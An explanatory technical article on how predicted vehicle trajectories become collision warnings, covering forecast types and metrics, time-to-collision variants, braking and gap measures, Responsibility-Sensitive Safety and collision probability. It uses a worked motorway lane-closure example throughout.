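# How predicted vehicle trajectories are turned into collision warnings

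## From a forecast to a warning: the steps and the terms

A collision warning system is equipment in a car or beside the road that alerts a driver when a crash is likely within the next few seconds. The simplest kind, forward collision warning, measures the distance and speed of the car ahead and sounds an alert when the gap is closing too fast. Automatic emergency braking uses much the same measurements and applies the brakes itself. More elaborate systems also compute a forecast of the positions a vehicle will probably occupy at fixed time steps over the next few seconds. Software then has to determine from two vehicles' forecasts whether to issue a warning.

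As an example, two cars are approaching a lane closure on a motorway. The road narrows from two lanes to one along a taper, the stretch over which cones or paint gradually close a lane. Lanes are 3.6 m wide, and each car is 5 m long and 2 m wide. Car A drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the through lane, the one that continues. Car B drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the closing lane, and its rear bumper is 10 m ahead of A's front bumper. Both cars keep to the middle of their lanes, which leaves a sideways gap of 1.6 m between them. The closing speed, the rate at which A gains on B, is 5 m/s. B's driver will soon have to merge in front of A, or slow down and merge behind it. It isn't yet obvious whether either driver should get a warning.

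### From sensor to alarm

The process begins with sensors. Radar measures distance and relative speed, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and cameras identify objects well but measure depth poorly. Detection software finds the vehicles in each frame. A tracker then links the detections over time, so that a car detected two metres further on a tenth of a second later counts as the same car. Most trackers smooth the result with a Kalman filter, which blends each noisy measurement with the position expected from earlier ones. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, warn that a tracker can do well on the usual benchmarks and still be unfit for safety work. Tracks tend to break off or swap identities just where two drivers are negotiating who goes first.

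A forecasting model extends each track, often with the help of a lane map, up to the prediction horizon, the number of seconds ahead it forecasts. The system then compares the forecasts for each pair of vehicles at each future time step. Abdelraouf, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2022) did this in *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections*, using a neural network trained on drone video of a large intersection in Orlando. The network uses 5 seconds of past motion to forecast each vehicle's position and heading every half second, up to 3 seconds ahead. Position, heading and size determine the vehicle's bounding box, a rectangle that represents its body seen from above. If two boxes overlapped at a future step, the researchers recorded a conflict and took the time until that step as the time-to-collision (TTC), the time left before contact.

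Comparing vehicles as rectangles rather than as centre points finds many more pairs with a low TTC. In an hour of traffic, the rectangle comparison found 240 cases in which a pair's TTC fell to 3 seconds or less, while the centre-point comparison found 102. At 2 seconds the counts were 126 and 11. The counts differ because vehicles' bodies are closer together than their centres. A and B, for example, are 3.6 m apart sideways when measured between centres, but only 1.6 m apart when measured between bodies. These counts don't show how many of the pairs were in real danger. Checking only every half second can also miss a predicted overlap. If two cars of this size cross at right angles at 15 m/s, each needs about 0.47 seconds to clear the other's path, so the entire overlap can fall between two checks.

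The comparison produces a score: a time, a distance, a required braking rate or a collision probability. A criterion is one of these quantities together with its threshold. When the score crosses the threshold, the system may warn immediately or wait until the score has stayed past it for some time. Lead time is the time between the warning and contact if nobody acts. A false alarm is a warning given when no collision would have happened even if nobody had reacted. A missed conflict is one for which the warning never came or came too late to use.

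### Drivers, planners and roadside units

In an automated vehicle, the same forecasts feed a planner, the software that picks the vehicle's path. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planner excludes candidate paths that could lead to a collision and selects a safe one from the rest. So in each pair of futures, one is a path the planner can drop. The planner can also reassess many times a second and respond by slowing slightly. A warning to a human is much blunter. It interrupts someone who may already have noticed the problem, and it must come early enough for that person to react.

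Bad forecasts can make a planner brake needlessly hard, drive overcautiously or, worse, choose an unsafe plan based on faulty assumptions (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025, *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*).

Sensor position also matters. An onboard system reads speed, steering and braking directly from its own car and doesn't have to transmit its alert, but a lorry in the next lane can hide the other vehicle completely. Roadside sensors can cover that blind spot and follow A and B at once. Salah and colleagues cite a scanning radius of up to 100 m for a standard lidar unit, which A covers in 4 seconds. However, a roadside unit has to get its warning to the driver by radio or on a sign, which adds delay. If processing and transmission take half a second, A travels 12.5 m in that time. *Historical Prediction Attention Mechanism based Trajectory Forecasting for Proactive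 Work Zone Safety* (Zhao, 2025) describes a roadside system of this kind for motorway work zones, which Zhao ran in simulation.

### What a forecast can look like

A constant-velocity model takes the least computation. It extends each vehicle's current speed and heading into a single straight line, so the lines for A and B are parallel. This works reasonably well for cars following a lane, but it worked badly at the Orlando intersection, where Abdelraouf and colleagues measured a mean position error of 0.18 m half a second ahead and 3.2 m three seconds ahead. Their network's error at three seconds was 0.74 m.

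A single predicted path can't represent two possible outcomes, however accurate it is on average. B will merge either in front of A or behind it, but the average of those two futures has B moving over right beside A, which both drivers will try to prevent. Most current models therefore output several modes, or alternative futures, such as "merges now" or "stays in lane", each with its own probability or confidence score. The typical number of modes is six, according to Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*.

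A fuller forecast also states how uncertain each position is. The model that Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *From Cues to Horizons*, propose is an example. For every mode and time step it outputs a two-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian), which takes five numbers: two for the centre, two for the spread along each axis and one for the correlation between the axes. The probability density for finding the vehicle at point $u$ at time $t$ is then

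$$P(u_t)=\sum_{c=1}^{C} p^c\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(u_t;\ \mu_t^c,\ \Sigma_t^c\right)$$

where $p^c$ is the probability of mode $c$, $\mu_t^c$ is the centre of its bell curve and $\Sigma_t^c$ holds the spreads and the correlation. The mode probabilities add up to 1. Other models drop individual vehicles and lay a grid over the road instead, with a probability for each cell that something will occupy it.

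A collision warning depends on what two vehicles will do together, and separate forecasts are a poor way to estimate this. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5 of driving through and 0.5 of waiting. Multiplying the two forecasts gives a probability of 0.25 that both drive through, but this assumes that neither driver responds to the other. A joint forecast gives each combination its own probability. It might give 0.49 to each of the two outcomes in which one car drives through and the other waits, 0.01 to both driving through and 0.01 to both waiting. Each car's own probability of driving through is still 0.5, but the probability that both do is 1/25 of what the separate forecasts give.

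One of the methods that Konstantinidis and colleagues evaluate builds joint forecasts with little computation, by multiplying the confidences of separate forecasts and keeping the highest-scoring combinations. With six modes each, two vehicles have 36 combinations and ten vehicles have about 60 million, so the method has to discard most of them along the way. Multiplying confidences also can't recover a dependence between vehicles that the separate forecasts left out. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, 2025) raises the same problem for planners, noting that a separate forecast averages over whatever the other vehicles might do and so can't show how one vehicle's motion influences another's. At a taper, that influence is most of what one wants to know, because whether B goes in front depends heavily on whether A makes room.

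### What counts as a conflict

Drivers nearly always merge without colliding, so an accurate forecast of A and B will nearly always show no collision. But that forecast already includes somebody braking, so it doesn't settle whether the situation deserves a warning.

Traffic-safety researchers faced a version of this problem when they wanted to study dangerous situations without waiting for crashes. At a workshop in Oslo in 1977, they agreed to define a traffic conflict as an observable situation in which at least two road users come so close in space and time that "there is a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". Oppe (1983), in *Joint International Study for the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques*, explains that the participants meant this mainly as an operational rule for separating conflicts from everything else. In practice, some research teams had observers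 look for sudden or evasive behaviour, while others measured quantities such as TTC. There is still no universal standard for identifying conflicts, according to *ROCO* (2023), which presents a dataset of conflicts at roundabouts.

The definition depends on its last clause, which refers to a collision that usually doesn't happen because somebody reacts. Recordings can't show that collision, so identifying a conflict requires a model of what would happen if nobody reacted. Salah and colleagues say this explicitly, writing that conflicts approach a collision "under some behavioral or kinematic model". Changing the model can change whether the same two cars count as being in conflict.

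"Unchanged" movement is also ambiguous. If A's driver is already braking, it could mean that A keeps its present speed or that it keeps braking at its present rate. A system that assumes the present speed will alert a driver who is already dealing with the problem. *HERMES* (2026), on conflict prediction at signalised intersections, lists this as a cause of false alarms from TTC. It also describes the opposite failure, in which TTC misses emerging hazards that the vehicles' current motion doesn't yet reflect. B may be such a hazard, because its current motion is straight ahead but its lane is about to end.

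A workable definition of a conflict for a warning system is a situation in which two road users will collide, or come dangerously close, unless one of them changes its motion. Only some encounters between road users are conflicts in this sense, and far fewer end in accidents. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explains that, under the 1977 wording, every conflict is a potential collision, and every collision was a conflict until it became unavoidable.

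The threshold between an encounter and a conflict can reverse a conclusion about which location is more dangerous. Oppe illustrated this with two hypothetical locations. The second looks more dangerous when all conflicts are counted, the two look about equal when only serious conflicts are counted, and the first looks worse when accidents are counted. Although Oppe was comparing locations, a warning threshold divides encounters in a similar way.

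### How researchers score forecasts

Researchers mostly judge forecasts by distance from what the vehicle really did. Write $\hat{x}_t$ for the forecast position at time step $t$, $x_t$ for the true one and $T$ for the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) of one forecast are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t-x_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{x}_T-x_T\rVert$$

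and a benchmark averages them over many vehicles. Neither depends on the direction of the error, which for a warning is a serious omission. If a forecast puts B 1.6 m too far along its lane, B's timing is off by 0.08 seconds. If it puts B 1.6 m too far towards A, the gap between the bodies is gone. Both errors add the same amount to the score. A related measure, the miss rate, has the same trouble. On Argoverse 2, a widely used collection of recorded traffic, a forecast counts as a hit if its endpoint lies within 2 m of the truth, and 2 m is more than the whole gap between A and B.

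With several modes, the convention is to score only the best one. For six modes, minFDE is

$$\text{minFDE}_6=\min_{k=1,\dots,6}\lVert \hat{x}^{k}_T-x_T\rVert$$

and minADE works the same way with the average error. There is a fair reason for this: if B had two reasonable options, a model shouldn't lose points for having listed the one B didn't take. But minFDE ignores the confidence scores. Suppose five modes keep B in its lane, with 98% of the probability between them, and the sixth has B merging, with 2%. If B merges and the sixth endpoint is 0.3 m off, the minFDE is 0.3 m, an excellent result. A warning system that weighted the modes by their probabilities would have treated the merge as a remote possibility.

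Knoche and colleagues explain that minFDE improves whenever one of the six modes gets very close to the truth, so a model can score better by placing several modes within the most likely future, even if they are redundant. Collision warning needs roughly the opposite, a spread of modes that includes rare futures, since these are often the dangerous ones. Some scores do reward coverage. Soft mAP, the main one on the Waymo benchmark, takes confidences into account and gives no credit for extra modes near one that has already matched the true path. Models tuned for one kind of score tend to do worse on the other, so a low minFDE is weak evidence that a forecast will produce good warnings.

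Scoring each vehicle separately also hides contradictions between their predictions. The best of A's six modes may have A holding its speed, while the best of B's has A slowing down and B merging in front of it. Waymo's benchmark also has joint versions of these errors, which take the minimum over the whole scene (*Mode Collapse Happens*, 2025), so a model has to get A and B right in the same mode.

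## Distance and time criteria

The simplest criterion is how close two vehicles will get if they follow their predicted trajectories. Other criteria use the same trajectories to calculate a time or a braking rate. None of the criteria in this section needs a probability, but each assumes something about what the two drivers will do, and that assumption makes the result useless in at least one ordinary traffic situation.

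### The smallest future distance

Write $g_x$ for the lengthwise gap between two bounding boxes and $g_y$ for the sideways gap, and count a gap as zero where the boxes overlap in that direction. If both boxes point along the road, the distance between them at time $t$, and its minimum over a prediction horizon $H$, are

$$d(t)=\sqrt{g_x(t)^2+g_y(t)^2},\qquad d_{\min}=\min_{0\le t\le H} d(t)$$

In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of more than thirty criticality measures, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) call the minimum predicted distance between two vehicles the distance of closest encounter. They pair it with the time at which it occurs, which a warning system needs to determine how urgent the problem is.

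If A and B hold their speeds and lanes, A's front bumper draws level with B's rear bumper after 2 s, and A is completely past B after 4 s. Between those times, the boxes are at their minimum distance of 1.6 m. Any normal overtaking manoeuvre by cars of this size in lanes of this width has the same minimum, so a system with a 2 m threshold would warn about all of them, while one with a 1 m threshold wouldn't warn about A and B. The criterion also ignores speed, so it treats two cars passing slowly in a car park the same as two cars passing at the same distance on a motorway. It also needs very good sideways accuracy, since even the Orlando network's error of 0.74 m at three seconds is nearly half the gap between A and B.

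### Time-to-collision

TTC is still the most used criterion, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), more than fifty years after Hayward introduced it in 1972. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{g_x}{v_A-v_B} & \text{if } v_A>v_B\\[2mm] \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

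For A and B this gives 10/5 = 2.0 s, which is how long A would have before a collision if B were already in A's lane. Westhofen and colleagues define TTC more generally, as the first moment at which the two vehicles touch under some model of motion, or infinity if they never do. By that definition the TTC of A and B is infinite, because they are in different lanes and A will pass B with 1.6 m to spare.

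A system that uses the simple formula therefore needs a rule for which vehicles count as being ahead. Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, describe a roadside lidar system they installed at an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Their software treats one car as following another if their headings differ by less than 30 degrees and the centre of the car in front is less than 3.66 m, a standard lane width, to either side. The centres of A and B are 3.6 m apart, so the rule would treat A as following B by a margin of 6 cm. The system's threshold is a TTC of 1.5 s, which A would reach half a second from now during an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. Bang and colleagues wrote the rule for an intersection, not a motorway, and suggest adding lane geometry.

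#### Close together at the same speed

Suppose B has merged in front of A, and A's driver has slowed to match B's speed of 20 m/s with 4 m left between the bumpers. The closing speed is now zero, so the TTC is infinite, and the cars will indeed never touch if neither driver changes anything. But if B then brakes at 6 m/s² and A's driver doesn't respond, the gap shrinks by $3t^2$ and is gone after 1.15 s. The problem remains if the speeds differ slightly. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the TTC would be 4 s, which is still far above a threshold like 1.5 s.

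Systems therefore add a condition on distance or headway. Headway is the time the following car needs to reach the place where the car in front is now, here 4/20 = 0.2 s. Westhofen and colleagues note that authorities in several countries use it in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines. A combined rule might warn when either the TTC or the headway is too short. Headway alone isn't enough, because it doesn't depend on the speed of the car in front. A car doing 25 m/s, 10 m behind another, has a headway of 0.4 s whether the car ahead is doing 25 m/s or standing still.

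Another criterion is the distance that would be left between the two cars if both braked to a stop. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists this as the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration. The following driver is assumed to keep a constant speed for a reaction time and then brake. If the cars have equal speeds and braking rates, their braking distances cancel, which leaves the gap minus the distance the following car covers during the reaction time. For the merged cars, a reaction time of 1 s gives 4 − 20 = −16 m, and a negative result means a crash.

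#### Which motion to assume

The simple formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds, while modified TTC assumes that they keep their current accelerations. If B is braking at 2 m/s², the lengthwise TTC falls from 2.0 s to about 1.5 s. If A is braking at 2 m/s² and B isn't, A never reaches B's bumper and the TTC is infinite. Modified TTC therefore prevents false alarms when the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a collision. But acceleration is harder to measure than speed. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, calculated it from successive speed readings and had to smooth the result, which delayed the signal by about 0.25 s. They considered the delay acceptable in their simulations, where the accelerations were steady.

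A learned forecast can replace both assumptions. St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno (2015), in *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis*, compared several ways of predicting motion on a very large set of recorded trajectories. They found that how well constant velocity works depends on the context, and recommended motion patterns learned from earlier traffic. They also advised summarising an encounter by the 15th percentile of its TTC values rather than the minimum, because a single badly measured position can make the minimum very low but has little effect on the percentile.

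Abdelraouf and colleagues trained a network in Orlando that makes learned forecasts of this kind. One recurrent part condenses a vehicle's past motion, and another generates its future motion one step at a time. Averaged over the 3-second horizon, the network's position error was 0.38 m, compared with 1.43 m for constant velocity and 0.83 m for a method that looks up what earlier vehicles did from the same spot. In one case, a driver in a left-turn lane accelerated behind another car, apparently expecting it to turn left as well. The car in front was making a U-turn and slowed sharply for a bus. The network forecast the slowing, the TTC dropped to 2.0 s, and the driver behind had to brake hard.

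The motion a system assumes also affects how many conflicts it finds. In an hour with 4,871 vehicles, the Orlando forecasts produced 45 pairs whose TTC fell to 1.5 s or less. In Chattanooga, where Bang and colleagues computed TTC from current speeds, their system flagged 257 pairs below 1.5 s in ten minutes. The comparison is rough because the sites and the tracking differ, but assuming constant speed is wrong for cars braking in a queue at a red light. Under that assumption, a driver who is stopping normally behind a queue has a short TTC until the car stops.

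 The lower count isn't automatically the better one, though, since a forecast that includes the driver's braking can hide cases that deserve a warning.

#### Boxes and centre points

In the Orlando comparison, using centre points missed a larger share of the pairs at a 2-second threshold than at 3 seconds, because TTC is longer between centres than between bumpers. The centres of A and B are 15 m apart lengthwise, so the TTC between them is 15/5 = 3.0 s, compared with 2.0 s between bumpers. A system that used centres would count this pair at a 3-second threshold but rate it as less urgent than it is, and would miss it at 2 seconds.

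The problem is worse for vehicles on crossing paths. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a model that treats vehicles as points will hardly ever predict a collision, because both points would have to be in the same place at the same moment.

Checking whether two vehicles' rectangles will overlap requires predicting heading as well as position. Three seconds ahead, the mean heading error in Orlando was 11 degrees for the constant-velocity model and 1.4 degrees for the network. Turning a 5 m car by 11 degrees about its centre moves its nose about half a metre sideways, enough to create or remove an overlap.

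### Contact from the side

Suppose B now drifts towards A's lane at 0.45 m/s. The sideways gap of 1.6 m closes in 1.6/0.45, or about 3.6 s. By then A has gained 17.8 m on B, so A's front bumper is past B's, but the rear 2.2 m of A is still alongside the front of B and the cars touch side to side. The simple TTC formula can't represent this collision because it accounts for motion in only one direction.

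Two-dimensional TTC computes a time for each direction and checks that the boxes overlap in the other direction at that time. With $u_x$ and $u_y$ for the lengthwise and sideways closing speeds,

$$t_x=\frac{g_x}{u_x},\qquad t_y=\frac{g_y}{u_y},\qquad \text{TTC}_{2D}=\min(t_x,\,t_y)$$

where a time counts as infinite if the gap isn't closing or the check fails. For A and B, $t_x$ is 2.0 s, but at that moment there is still 0.7 m between them sideways, so it doesn't count. At 3.6 s they do overlap lengthwise, and the result is 3.6 s. The answer is sensitive to the sideways speed: at 0.39 m/s, A would get past before the sides met and the result would be infinite.

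Some systems add a margin around the vehicles. *AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a TTC for each mode of a forecast and counts a collision as soon as the lengthwise and sideways separations are both below set thresholds. If the thresholds amount to 2 m of free space lengthwise and 1 m sideways, the drifting B and A meet both conditions after 1.6 s instead of 3.6 s.

Wu and colleagues conclude that TTC calculated with constant velocity systematically overestimates the time left. In their tests on recorded motorway traffic, assuming constant velocity gave an average position error of 1.49 m, compared with 0.74 m when they assumed a vehicle would keep its recent average acceleration and turning rate. In one dense scene, the constant-velocity TTC for the most threatening vehicle was about 2.3 s, while their own estimates were mostly around 2 s. Because this compares only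 predictions, it doesn't establish which would have matched a real crash.

#### Lorries with trailers

The basic form of two-dimensional TTC, which Guo and co-workers proposed in 2023, assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction throughout. This assumption is acceptable when a car changes lanes slowly. But when a tractor pulls a semitrailer into another lane, the two point in different directions, and the long side of the trailer can hit a car that the tractor has already cleared.

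Behera and colleagues extended the measure to such lorries. They first express the tractor's position, speed and dimensions relative to the direction of the car, and compute when the tractor and car would touch. They then move the tractor forward in small steps up to that time, work out the trailer's angle from the joint between tractor and trailer, and check at each step whether the trailer touches the car. The result is the earlier of the two contact times. The method has two versions, one assuming constant speed and the other constant acceleration.

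Both versions were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 30 cut-ins in which a lorry moved in front of a faster-accelerating car. The trailers were 11, 13 or 15 m long. Fifteen runs ended in a sideswipe and 15 in a rear-end collision. The new measures predicted a collision in every run, as did the older two-dimensional measure, applied separately to tractor and trailer. The new measures correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the older measure.

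Timing estimates for sideswipes also improved. At 1.38 s before contact, a median driver response time from earlier research, the older measure had a mean error of 32.3%, compared with 9.7% for the new measure with constant speed and 12.2% with constant acceleration. Behera and colleagues describe this as a reduction of approximately 20%, which is correct in percentage points, but the error fell by more than 60% relative to the older measure. For rear-end collisions, the older measure was slightly better, with an error of 4.8% against 6.2% and 5.5% for the new ones. In the sideswipe they show in detail, ordinary TTC predicted a collision at first, then switched to infinity, meaning no collision, about 1.6 s before the vehicles touched.

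These results are encouraging for the last second or so before contact, but the predictions were much less stable two seconds before a sideswipe. For the constant-speed version, the interquartile range was 1.3 to 3.1 s wide, depending on the trailer, and each range comes from only five runs. Because every run ended in a collision, the cut-in tests can't show how often the measures would raise a false alarm during a lane change that ends safely.

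### Required braking

A TTC of 2.0 s may call for a light touch on the brake or for an emergency stop. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) separates these cases. If A brakes at a constant rate $a$, it loses its closing speed $u$ in $u/a$ seconds, and the gap shrinks by $u^2/2a$ in the meantime. Setting that equal to the available gap gives

$$\text{DRAC}=\frac{(v_A-v_B)^2}{2g_x}$$

For A and B, the DRAC is 25/20 = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. A car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s from 50 m away also has a TTC of 2.0 s, but its DRAC is 625/100 = 6.25 m/s², which is close to full emergency braking.

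DRAC assumes that the driver brakes immediately and that the car in front keeps its present speed. If A's driver does nothing, the required braking rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Time from now (s) | Gap (m) | Lengthwise TTC (s) | DRAC (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A driver who takes a second to react therefore needs twice the braking that the formula gave at the start. If B is also braking, its deceleration is added to the braking A needs. With B braking at 3 m/s², A needs 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 m/s² at the start.

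DRAC has the same blind spot as TTC. For the merged cars doing 20 m/s with 4 m between them it is zero, because there is no closing speed to lose. It also allows A to end up touching B's bumper. Deceleration to safety time, another measure in Westhofen and colleagues' review, corrects this by subtracting a safety gap from the distance available:

$$\text{DST}=\frac{(v_A-v_B)^2}{2\,(g_x-v_B\,t_s)}$$

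Here $t_s$ is the time gap that A should still have when the speeds match. To finish 0.4 s behind B, A would have to brake at 25/4 = 6.25 m/s², compared with 1.25 m/s² to only avoid contact. A cannot finish 0.5 s behind without first coming closer than that, because half a second at B's speed is 10 m, the whole of the present gap. The same two cars can therefore need gentle or emergency braking, depending on whether the aim is to avoid contact or to keep a modest distance.

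### Time gaps at a shared piece of road

Two cars can cross the same spot a third of a second apart and never have a finite TTC, because they never touch. Post-encroachment time (PET) was designed for such near misses. It is the time between the first vehicle leaving a shared piece of road and the second one arriving:

$$\text{PET}=t_{\text{arrive}}^{\,\text{second}}-t_{\text{leave}}^{\,\text{first}}$$

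PET can be measured from recordings without a motion model, but only after both vehicles have passed. A warning system has to forecast when the first vehicle will leave the shared area and when the second will enter it. Bang and colleagues do this for vehicle pairs that are crossing or changing lanes, and for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Their software places a bounding box at each forecast position, every 0.2 s up to 2.4 s ahead, finds where the two vehicles' boxes intersect, and calculates when each vehicle enters and leaves that area. A forecast PET below 1.5 s counts as a conflict.

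In ten minutes at the Chattanooga intersection, this criterion flagged 783 pairs of vehicles among 842 tracks. Nearly all the values were close to zero, and raising the threshold from 0.5 s to 2.4 s added only about 2% more detections. The values for real near misses would surely be more spread out.

Bang and colleagues give two explanations. If neither vehicle has left the shared area when the forecast ends, the software sets the PET to zero, the most dangerous value. The forecasting model also tends to predict that vehicles will go straight on when they are slowing or turning, which creates crossing conflicts that don't exist. The published algorithm suggests a third cause. It compares the two boxes at the same time step, so it would find vehicles that overlap but miss those that use the same spot a moment apart. The accompanying text, however, describes comparing the whole areas that the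 vehicles sweep out.

PET is harder to apply to a merge because there is no single crossing point, so the result depends on where one chooses to measure it. Suppose B moved into A's lane at once and both cars kept their speeds. At the current position of B's rear bumper, the PET would be 0.4 s, the same as A's headway. It would be 0.3 s at a point 10 m beyond that position and zero at 40 m beyond it, where A catches up with B.

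### Assuming the worst instead of forecasting

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the forecast with a set of rules that an automated car could provably follow. Its central idea is a minimum distance that is safe even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

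Lengthwise, the assumed sequence is as follows. The front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$, during which it may even be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. The rear car must have enough room not to hit the front car, which gives

$$d_{\text{long}}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

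where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, quotes example values of 0.3 s for the response, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² for the weakest and strongest braking. With A behind B at their present speeds, the terms are 7.5 + 0.09 + 81.9 − 25, so the safe distance is 64.5 m. The actual gap is 10 m.

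When two cars travel at the same speed, time to collision (TTC) is infinite, but Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) still gives a finite safe distance. At 20 m/s that distance is 34 m, so two cars 4 m apart after a merge are too close.

Sideways, the model assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they stop drifting. If car $i$ is moving towards the other at speed $v_i$, it covers

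$$s_i=v_i\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_i+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $a$ is the sideways acceleration and $b$ the sideways braking. The safe distance is $\mu+s_1+s_2$, with a small margin $\mu$ because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Take 0.2 m/s² for $a$, 0.8 m/s² for $b$ and 0.2 m for $\mu$ as an illustration. With B drifting at 0.45 m/s, the safe sideways distance is then 0.52 m.

A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so ordinary overtaking doesn't set off an alarm. A and B are much too close lengthwise, but their sideways gap is 1.6 m, so the situation isn't dangerous for now. If B keeps drifting, the sideways gap falls to 0.52 m after 2.4 s, a little over a second before contact.

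The order in which the distances become unsafe determines who has to respond. Here the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so B must stop drifting and A needn't brake. If B keeps drifting, A must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. A warning system can use this order to decide which driver to alert first.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if everyone responds in this way and stays within the assumed limits, which include the front car braking no harder than 8 m/s². This is because when a distance first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required response to prevent a crash.

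#### Is RSS too cautious?

One objection is that drivers in dense traffic don't leave this much room. At 25 m/s, the example values require 50 m between cars, which with 5 m cars allows about 1,600 vehicles an hour in a lane. Busy motorway lanes often carry 2,000 or more. The objection is particularly strong at a lane closure. If B has to merge in front of A and the safe distance is 64.5 m, B can't merge until A is that far behind or slows down. Even with both cars at 20 m/s, B would need a 34 m gap behind it, which may never appear in a queue of merging traffic.

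Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were aware of this. They say that a rule under which drivers change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust would be overcautious and block traffic, and they want a car without priority to be able to merge as long as the other car can stop in time. They mainly reply that the distances depend on the parameters, which regulators should set to reasonable values. Assuming that the front car can brake without limit would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which they agree is incompatible with normal traffic. In the example, that assumption would raise the distance from 64.5 m to 89.5 m.

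*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes RSS as promising safety without overcaution. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts the model to human drivers and argues that most drivers would not mind mild interventions by the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still builds on the model's lengthwise and sideways distances.

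The reply is partly fair, but less cautious assumptions weaken the guarantee. Most of the 64.5 m comes from assuming that A may brake only half as hard as B. If both brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to 23.6 m, which is much more practical in heavy traffic, but the guarantee then fails whenever A's tyres or brakes are worse than B's or A's driver brakes less firmly. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS misses some cases on slopes and changing road surfaces, and that it leaves out uncertainty in sensor measurements. Leaving out this uncertainty is serious for A and B because a half-metre error in B's sideways position is about as large as the entire sideways distance the model requires.

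## Computing a collision probability

An error of half a metre in B's position can change the result of any criterion that follows a single predicted path. A collision probability is less sensitive to a small error in one position because it uses the whole spread of the forecast. It is also something a driver would understand. In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) ask "What is the probability of collision within the next three seconds?" and argue that one of the usual calculations doesn't answer this question.

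### Overlap at a single moment

That calculation starts by choosing a future time $t$. The forecast gives a probability density for B's position and heading relative to A at that time, and the software adds up the density over every combination in which the two bounding boxes overlap:

$$P_{\text{overlap}}(t)=\iiint_{D} p_t(x,y,\psi)\,dx\,dy\,d\psi$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are B's relative position, $\psi$ is its relative heading, and $D$ is the set of combinations in which the vehicles overlap. The result is the overlap probability, the probability that both vehicles occupy the same space at time $t$. The collision probability is the probability that they touch at any moment up to the prediction horizon. Papers often call the overlap probability a "collision probability". *LAVQA* (2025), on sharing control between a self-driving car and a human, does this. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss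 Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the overlap probability the "collision state probability" and the collision probability the "collision event probability".

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose B has already moved into A's lane, still 10 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, and the forecast contains only three futures:

| Future | Probability | Boxes begin to overlap | Boxes are clear again |
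|---|---|---|---|
| A's driver brakes in time | 0.70 | never | – |
| B brakes at 8 m/s², A's driver does nothing | 0.10 | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Both cars hold their speeds | 0.20 | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |

The boxes become clear again because nothing in such a forecast stops the cars when they hit. They simply pass through each other.

The probability of a collision within three seconds is 0.30, but the overlap probability never reaches that value. It is 0.10 for a while, then zero, then 0.20, where it remains at three seconds. By then the hard-braking future no longer counts because its boxes have already separated, and the remaining overlap comes from collisions that began a second earlier. Altendorfer and Wilkmann raise both problems. In one of their examples, the overlap probability peaked after the TTC, too late to help avoid a crash.

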